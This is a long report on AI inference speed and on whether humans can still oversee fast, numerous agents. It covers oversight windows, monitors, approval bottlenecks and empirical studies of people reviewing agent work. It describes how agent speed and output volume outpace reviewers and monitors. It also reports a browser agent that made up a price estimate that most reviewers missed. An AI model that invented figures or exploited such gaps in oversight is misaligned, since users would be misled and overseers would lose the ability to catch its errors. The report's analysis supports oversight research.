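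The proof has passed a computer check, but mathematicians are still working out what OpenAI proved and how. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Clay Institute hadn't accepted the result when it was announced. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If it is correct, it will make OpenAI's conclusion more secure, but not the written argument for it.

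### Whether gains from inference can last

Ord argues that progress will slow because it relies increasingly on spending more each time someone uses a model. In his account, reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of long reasoning. Most of the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to the reasoning model 3.7 came from using about 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every customer, but the cost of the extra tokens recurs with every use.

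Ord then compares the gains from longer reasoning and from more reinforcement learning. The same o1 chart shows both, and 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that training would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference. That is a round number, as the o1 slope gives about 4,300-fold and a later chart for o3 gives about 7,400-fold. The differences hardly matter, since no developer can keep multiplying its training budget by factors this large.

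The increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training. If it cost 1% as much as pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a tenfold increase added only 9% to the total. By July 2025, xAI's figures for Grok 4 suggested that the two stages cost about the same. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5. That leaves longer reasoning as the main way to turn computing into better results, and Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

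In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted that new abilities can be expensive at first but argued that the expense doesn't last. In April 2025, o4-mini on high reasoning needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 on low reasoning reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The time fell further, since at the same speed per user GPT-5.2 would write its tokens in less than an eighth of the time.

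Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of doing a given job with a model generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and that there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent.

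On reinforcement learning, Epoch AI objects that Ord relies on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. The points are few, but Ord's paper reproduces a version of the chart with the numbers, which confirm the 100-fold range. Better training methods can also change the slope. In a much smaller-scale experiment, a method called Scaled RL gained more than twice as much from extra computing as GRPO, an older one.

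Ord also examines agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by how long it takes a person. He divides the cost of a task by that length to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same rate as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. A 45-minute task therefore cost about $10 and a two-hour task $240, about 24 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. On tasks at the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

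Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models may be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens because it needs more effort for the same task or because it now finishes larger tasks, and the total bill doesn't show which. Spending more on larger tasks is no more worrying than paying an engineer eight times as much for a day's work as for an hour's. Redwood thinks unsustainable spending probably isn't behind most recent progress. However, Ord's hourly rate already adjusts for task length, so the distinction doesn't explain why GPT-5's rate rose ninefold between shorter and longer tasks.

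In the Erdős results, only the newest model solved any problem at $300, so capability was still rising at a fixed budget in autumn 2026, at least in mathematics. But three of the five problems Astra solved cost more than $300 every time it solved them, which fits Ord's point about the edge of a model's ability.

### Faster research on AI itself

Extra capability could compound in AI research, since better models can help build better models and faster software to run them. A small part of this loop already exists, because OpenAI's models helped write code for Astra Ultrafast.

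The laboratories use a great deal of AI labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected the companies' own figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much sooner the research finishes.

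Pistillo and colleagues argue that people are increasingly the slowest stage of AI research. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, generating tokens instantly would then make a session at most 1.25 times as fast. But a researcher may keep several sessions open and leave most of them waiting on purpose, so an idle session doesn't necessarily delay a project.

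The closest thing to a measured effect on research comes from METR. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, AI systems inside Anthropic are probably helping it improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Better models and more agents could produce that gain without faster token generation.

The Navier–Stokes run is a poor guide to the pace of AI research. Agents can write and check a proof entirely in software, and Lean confirms the result in hours. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes scarce chips and often days. Understanding AI suggests that this year's mathematical results resemble the optimisation work that improves AI models, but adds that nobody knows whether they will speed up that work.

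To isolate the effect of speed, a laboratory could give similar research teams the same model and the same number of tokens, some at Standard speed and others at Ultrafast, and compare what they finish. Cerebras' test also held the model fixed, but it measured time saved on set professional tasks, not whether people used that time to make more discoveries.

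## Arguments about supervising systems that work faster than people

Stopping an agent that has started on a mistaken or harmful course takes three steps. A person or monitoring software has to notice the problem. A person then has to review what the agent has done and decide whether to intervene. Somebody then has to stop the agent and any subagents it has started. The agent keeps working throughout, so the intervention comes in time only if the three steps together take less time than the oversight window.

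### How much an agent does before anyone stops it

The work that agents do before someone intervenes is

work = speed of each agent × number of agents × (noticing + reviewing + stopping)

Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to notice a problem, 4 to review it and 1 to stop the agent. At 50 tokens a second, close to the Standard speed of many flagship models, one agent can write 45,000 tokens in those 15 minutes. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed OpenAI claims for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, it can write 675,000.

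A supervisor can read only a fraction of that. One reading-time calculator estimates that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, takes 5 hours 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The table uses the same speed.

| | 50 tokens a second | 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens one agent writes in 15 minutes | 45,000 | 675,000 |
| The same in words | 34,000 | 506,000 |
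| Time a person needs to read it all | 2 hours 15 minutes | 33 hours 45 minutes |
| Share a person can read in 15 minutes | 11% | 0.7% |

The faster agent writes nearly six books the length of Bostrom's. A reviewer doesn't have to read every word, and a good summary could save most of the reading time. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking code or a proof takes longer.

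An agent's speed also determines whether a supervisor who takes 15 minutes to respond can stop it in time. If a harmful course of action takes 90,000 tokens, the slower agent needs 30 minutes, so the supervisor stops it halfway. The faster agent finishes in two minutes, before the supervisor can respond.

The formula assumes that the agent keeps working during the review. An operator can instead set the software to pause the agent as soon as a monitor flags something. The agent then produces almost no tokens while it is reviewed and stopped. This cuts the faster agent's output from 675,000 tokens to 450,000, and only noticing problems sooner can reduce it further.

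### From Bostrom's fast minds to overloaded reviewers

Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" to mean a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum. His simplest example is a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain would read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To the emulation running at 10,000 times, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, and a human supervisor's reaction would seem just as slow.

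Bostrom's multiples come from a thought experiment. Ten years later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* that existing systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds, or 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds means producing about 33 tokens a second. Amodei assumed that much more capable systems, which he described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would work at about the same speed.

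*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI models that are both fast and numerous. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. OpenBrain's staff need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. They can read only a small minority of its output, so weaker AI models monitor the rest. By September, 300,000 copies of a successor think about 50 times as fast as people and get through a year of work every week, and the staff can barely follow along.

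For each of these speeds, the next table shows how long a person working without a break would take to do what the system does during a 15-minute delay.

| Source | Speed compared with a person | Human time equal to a 15-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower example | 10,000 times | 104 days |
| Bostrom, higher example | 1,000,000 times | 29 years |
| Amodei | 10 to 100 times | 2.5 to 25 hours |
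| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 30 times | 7.5 hours |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 50 times | 12.5 hours |

How many times faster a model is than a person depends on which human activity it is compared with. A chart in *AI 2027* puts human thinking at 10 words a second, so a model writing 50 tokens a second is about 4 times as fast as a person thinks, and it is 9 times as fast as a person reads.

Papers from 2026 treat the problem as a practical one for companies that already use agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it "oversight saturation". Agents act faster and in greater numbers than their human overseers can follow, and the overseers start to trust the output without checking it. After many approval requests they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills to judge the work.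 Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, ask whether the European Union's AI Act deals with the problem. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the justice system. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand what they are doing and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that its actions can be stopped or reversed. When an agent is in a new situation, nobody may have specified in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, and there may be no safe earlier state to roll back to.

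### How the forecasts have fared

The predictions about speed have held up well. Amodei wrote that larger models slow systems down, faster chips speed them up, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out. The nearly flat Standard speeds of 2025 and 2026 fit that. Fast modes then exceeded those speeds. One commercial service runs at 750 tokens a second, which is about 56 times human thinking speed by the *AI 2027* baseline of 10 words a second. It reached the scenario's September 2027 speed a year early. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, runs at about 22 times human speed in its Ultrafast version.

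The numbers of copies also look achievable. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's January prediction that computing clusters would be able to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed by about 2027. Epoch AI estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could support at least 33 million frontier agents, which is consistent with that prediction.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measured progress in AI ability had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario has a superhuman programmer arriving 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, which points to early 2028. The AI Futures Project had already moved its median forecast back by a year and a half in July 2025, though it still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

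Amodei's dates also look early. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026, and in January 2026 he said it could come within one to two years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

Supervisors therefore already face the speed and much of the volume in these forecasts, but the agents they supervise still need a lot of human direction. This gives people more chances to notice a problem without reducing the amount of output they have to check.

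### Agents wait for tools, networks and people

One objection is that agents do far less in 15 minutes than their token speed implies, because they spend much of the time waiting. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second and spends 48% of its time on tools, the highest share in the measurements of agent workloads, writes about 23,000 tokens in 15 minutes. By Amdahl's law, raising its speed to 750 tokens a second increases its output to only about 45,000 tokens, so the supervisor has about twice as much to review instead of 15 times as much.

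Amodei points out that some delays are physical, since cell cultures and animal experiments take days or months however clever the scientist is. He expects powerful AI to make biological discovery about 10 times as fast, but doubts it could fit 100 years of progress into one. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI equivalent to 50,000 programmers working at 30 times human speed makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only 4 times as fast.

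In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, replies that AI research inside a data centre avoids most physical bottlenecks, such as the time needed to build factories or satisfy regulators. This is only partly convincing, because even in the scenario a shortage of chips for experiments limits OpenBrain's progress.

A better reply is that waiting reduces the agent's average speed, but the time a supervisor has to step in may depend on the agent's fastest stretch. An agent that spends an hour on tests can delete a database with one command. If it needs 3,000 tokens to decide on the command and write it, that takes a minute at 50 tokens a second and 4 seconds at 750. The hour of testing helps the supervisor only if a warning sign appears during it.

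### Holding irreversible steps for approval

An operator can let an agent run at full speed and still require human approval for the few steps that nobody can undo. The agent can draft a payment, a software release or a deletion in seconds, but the action does not take effect until a person approves it, so the reviewer can take as long as they need. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible or unusual ones.

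Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that safeguards don't necessarily fail when developers change an AI system faster than others can assess the changes. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and the developer can delay its release until new restrictions are ready. The paper is conceptual and contains no data. Its reasoning also applies to single tasks, where a fast agent with narrow permissions can be safer than a slow one with broad permissions.

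The objection to requiring approvals is that they become the bottleneck and companies drop them. Suppose an agent needs approval once every 45,000 tokens and each review takes 5 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, a request arrives every 15 minutes, so one reviewer can handle three agents. At 750 tokens a second, a request arrives every minute, so one agent needs five reviewers. The company has paid extra for speed and must now either hire more people or leave the agent idle, while a competitor without approvals finishes first. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of oversight can undermine the main selling point of agents, that they work on their own.

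A company may also keep the approval step but stop doing real reviews. Sienicki and Sienicki say a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. A load limit keeps approvals meaningful, but it makes agents wait for people, and competitors have a reason to avoid that delay.

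None of these papers measures how often companies give up approvals for this reason. The argument rests on incentives, but companies also have an incentive to keep approvals, since losing customers' data harms the company too. Law could strengthen that incentive, but the EU's rules leave a gap. Gardhouse and colleagues find that providers have to design oversight measures, while the companies that use the systems have no clear duty to put them into practice. The obligations for high-risk systems also don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents may not count as high-risk.

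For steps that someone has identified in advance as irreversible, requiring human approval is still the best way to supervise systems that work faster than people, but it does not protect against steps that nobody recognised as dangerous.

### Monitors speed up too

The chips that make agents faster can also run the software that checks those agents. Checking is mostly reading, which takes a chip far less time than writing. By Epoch AI's formulas, a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could read the faster agent's 675,000 tokens, split into 8,000-token pieces, in about a tenth of a second.

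Monitoring also costs much less than the work itself. At GPT-6 Astra's Standard prices, writing 675,000 tokens costs about $34, and having a second copy of Astra read them costs less than $7. GPT-5.6 Luna could read them for about 70 cents. The monitor would cost more if it reasoned at length before each verdict or also read the files and web pages the agent used.

A monitor can therefore reduce the noticing delay from minutes to seconds, and it keeps up when the agents get faster. In the 15-minute example, noticing accounts for two-thirds of the delay. If a monitor notices the problem and pauses the agent after 10 seconds, an agent running at 750 tokens a second has written 7,500 tokens, fewer than the 45,000 that the slow agent wrote under the original delays.

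However, monitors still pass uncertain cases to people. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each taking one action a minute, and the monitor flags one action in 1,000. At 5 minutes per flag, the resulting 600 flags an hour occupy 50 reviewers full time. If the number of actions grows 4.6-fold in a year, as the world's capacity for agent requests recently did, the company needs 230 reviewers, unless the monitor improves enough to flag only one action in 4,600. Faster chips don't make a monitor more accurate, though cheaper tokens let it spend longer on each decision.

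The cases that reach people are also the hardest, so each may take longer than an average review. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 helps the human staff keep up with Agent-3, but it is less capable and so may not understand Agent-3's most advanced work. This gap would remain even if both models ran slowly.

### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. If they are right, a fast model has little effect on a hospital or a bank until staff have rebuilt their procedures around it, and staff can build in oversight as they do so. Adoption would also be slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because the rules there are strictest.

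One reply to the argument from slow adoption is that AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Alexander expects that during rapid progress they might release few new models and use the best ones for their own research. At least one laboratory uses agents on a large scale. Apollo Research gives a figure of about 30,000 working inside Anthropic at one time. Slow adoption would therefore give most of the economy more time but offer little protection in the laboratories, where the newest models are used first.

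### Faster copies or more copies

Several of these arguments depend on the agents' total output, so it makes no difference whether the agents are faster or there are more of them. Fifteen agents at 50 tokens a second and one agent at 750 both write 675,000 tokens in 15 minutes. If approval requests arrive at the same rate per token, the two cases need the same number of reviewers.

The fast agent shortens the oversight window, though, while slow agents working separately do not. In 15 minutes, the 15 slow agents each get halfway through a 90,000-token course of action, while the fast agent could finish seven of them one after another. The slow agents' work is also easier to divide among reviewers, because 15 people can each read one agent's output in 2 hours 15 minutes. If they split the fast agent's output instead, each sees part of one long chain of decisions, and they have to put the parts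 together before anyone can judge the whole. Slow agents can also shorten the window if they divide one plan among themselves, as OpenAI's did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Operators often start many agents from the same instructions, and Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can then appear in all of them at once. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that the number of copies is a poor measure of what a system can do, because the copies may not work independently and may share weaknesses. Many copies also take longer to stop, since halting one agent may leave the subagents it started still running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown on to the subagents, giving each agent a time limit and capping how many can run at once. These measures shorten the stopping delay however fast the agents write, but a person or a monitor still has to notice the problem first.

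## Studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents

In 2026, researchers began measuring whether people keep reading the work of AI agents when there is more of it than they can read. The evidence comes from company records, usage logs, laboratory tests and interviews. Most of it concerns software development, because programmers were the first to use agents heavily and their tools record who approved each change.

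A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague inspects before merging it into the shared code. Researchers can count pull requests and the comments on them to tell how much code a team wrote and how much of it someone else looked at.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. Developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work.

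AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same over the same months. Its main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

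The whole company submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the starting shares describe early 2025.

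| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, only a little more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra code was approved without comment or received no human review.

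A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they read it, found it short and clear, and had nothing to add. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

AI reviewers took over much of the checking, covering about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end, so at least half of the changes that no person reviewed got an automated check.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues treat that as flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

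These measures can miss a lot, because a revert happens only after somebody finds the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. The result rules out a collapse within months but not a slow build-up of hidden faults.

Review was also slower for AI-written pull requests, which took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The company began approving some changes automatically towards the end of the study, which shortened the measured delay, so the real delay was probably longer.

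### Much more code, slightly more finished software

That company may be unusual, since it was keen on AI and had many new projects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, using Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. It compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

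Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work alone wrote 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of edits) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally (an assumption for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

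output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, 2.5 times as much code raises output by 23%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%, so nearly all the possible gain has already happened. Doubling human effort would double the maximum output.

The model fits the pattern, but Demirer and colleagues didn't observe people reviewing code, so they are inferring the human bottleneck. Other explanations also fit. With 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases, each release could contain about twice as many changes. Some of the extra code may also be experiments that nobody meant to publish. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose after mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't, so a shortage of users, as well as of reviewers, may limit output.

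### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce offers more direct evidence that people have become the slowest part of the work. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a post on a software company's blog, says that agents spend 80% of an interactive Claude session waiting for a person to answer, and Inc. Russia says the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead says that 80% of session delays come from waiting for people, which would be a weaker claim if agents are seldom delayed.

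In March, agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its staff for the first time, and by August they worked six hours for every human hour. At that ratio, someone who only supervised would have 10 minutes for each hour of agent work. Fortin reports that even non-technical staff would need more than half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools to manage their agents, and the share of interactive sessions devoted to this rose from 10% to 22%.

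SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses recorded Claude and Codex sessions, found that 91.6% of session time passed between an agent's answer and the person's next message. The median reply took 86 seconds, but a few very long gaps, including one of 31 days, raised the average to about 39 minutes. This suggests that much of the waiting time was not spent in a queue for human attention.

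The slowest 10% of replies account for most of the waiting time. At an average of 39 minutes, 100 replies take 65 hours in total. According to SyFI TraceLab, 90% of replies came within about 15 minutes, so the fastest 90 take at most about 22.5 hours, and the other ten must make up nearly two-thirds of the total. A gap of several hours may mean that the person was reading the agent's work, but it could equally mean that they were in a meeting, were asleep or had forgotten to close the session.

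The idle share is therefore weak evidence about how long people need to review. It also doesn't show that supervision is failing, because the person controls the pace while an agent waits for an answer. Supervisors would have more reason to worry if the idle share fell because agents had stopped asking questions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June Anthropic had already described human code review as its constraint. Both that statement and the workforce study come from insiders, and the study covers a company whose staff know the tools unusually well.

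### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 previous sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each action and instead stepped in when something looked wrong, which could be a sensible way to use limited attention. They may also have given the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often. And people who didn't trust the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, so the comparison may not show how individual users change with experience.

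Anthropic reports that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions make sense when the agent makes fewer mistakes, but the data can't show whether staff still caught the mistakes that remained.

The median work step lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. Faster token generation could shorten the time for human oversight most during these long, unattended steps.

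Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The more expertise a person has in the subject, the more work Claude does per instruction. The people who may be best able to spot an error therefore let the agent do the most work between instructions.

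### Finding mistakes in finished work

None of the field data show how many mistakes people overlook, because nobody knows how many there were. An experiment can measure this by using tasks with known answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots.

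In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate, and only three people noticed. Across all three tasks, 16 of 31 attempts ended with an error. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

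The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a text summary cited the evidence for each claim, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each design, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most.

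Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface organized around the specification, with each item linked to the relevant step, and compared it with the original display. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
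| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they had missed one.

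With so few participants, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand, and software might write worse ones.

The low catch rate is still informative, because the conditions favoured the reviewer. In the third study the agent had finished, nobody was waiting, and each person had one answer to check. They took about four minutes on average, so most had time left. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with an agent that usually succeeds. Some also said they wouldn't put this much effort into checking in everyday life. People with a queue of agents to review would probably catch fewer errors.

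The errors were hard to see partly because they weren't in the agent's list of steps. Such a list shows the pages the agent visited, but not a better source it never looked for or a choice it made without mentioning it. Reviewers would not find these errors by spending more time reading the list.

### What developers say they do

Developers who supervise agents at work know that they can't check everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 people who used coding agents professionally, most of them daily. Developers restrict the agent before it starts, agree on a plan with it, watch it work and review the result.

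The first two happen before the agent has written any code, so its speed doesn't affect them. Studies that count only reviews of finished work miss this part of oversight and may make oversight look weaker than it is.

The interviews also show how developers cope with more code than they can read. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. This saves time, but tests only check what somebody thought to test, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

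Twelve of the 17 interviewees work at the same large company as the researchers, and all had chosen to use agents regularly. Interviews like these can identify shortcuts but can't show how common they are or how many errors get through. The researchers expect less experienced users to have more trouble.

### Approval fatigue, automation bias and lost skills

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, leaving them less prepared to take over when a machine fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents, arguing that supervising an agent wears down the abilities needed to supervise it.

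Their paper argues a position and contains no new data. It draws on research about several mechanisms, and the evidence that they affect people who supervise current agents is much stronger for some than for others.

| Mechanism | What it means | Evidence with current agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | After many requests, people approve without paying attention | Approvals without comment doubled per reviewer, as He and colleagues found, but nobody measured attention |
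| Automation bias | People accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong | Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in the test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, with no comparison group working without an agent |
| Loss of awareness | People who only watch lose track of what the system is doing | Accounts from users and developers |
| Loss of skill | People who stop doing a task get worse at judging it | Mostly studies of other AI tools, including one on essay writing |
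| Feedback from tired reviewers | Developers train models on careless approvals, which rewards work that is easy to approve | None, since Mitchell and colleagues put it forward as a possibility |

Automation bias has come closest to being tested directly. Participants explained their mistakes as the theory predicts, citing a process that looked sensible or simply the fact that evidence was given. But they might have got the same questions wrong working alone. Approval fatigue is harder to establish, because the records look the same whether a reviewer trusted a colleague's routine change or had stopped reading.

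Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The Claude Code data give the objection some support, since experienced users interrupt more often, but nobody has checked whether they interrupt at the right moments.

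Mitchell and colleagues propose measures that don't depend on the reviewer staying alert. An organisation can rotate reviewers, keep the people who benefit from an approval away from the decision, and ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. It can also track whether reviews get shorter while the work gets more complex. But monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and people who know their reading time is being measured may leave the page open longer.

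### Speed, volume, difficulty or incentives

The evidence is strongest for the effect of code volume. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of detailed reviews per person stayed about the same while more code kept arriving, which is what you would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. The result would be the same whether many slow agents or a few fast ones wrote the code, because the reviewers read it after the agents had finished.

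Errors can be hard to find even when reviewers have enough time. Participants in the browser-agent experiment reviewed one task at a time, with time to spare, and still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Hiring more reviewers would help with a backlog of pull requests, but the new reviewers would still miss errors that the agent's record doesn't reveal.

Incentives probably made the company's reviews less thorough, though He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of incentives from that of volume. The chief technology officer's target counted merged pull requests but not how carefully they were reviewed. The company could have hired more reviewers or slowed the agents down, but it chose to send more work through automated review. An operator under less pressure to ship might have made a different choice with the same tools.

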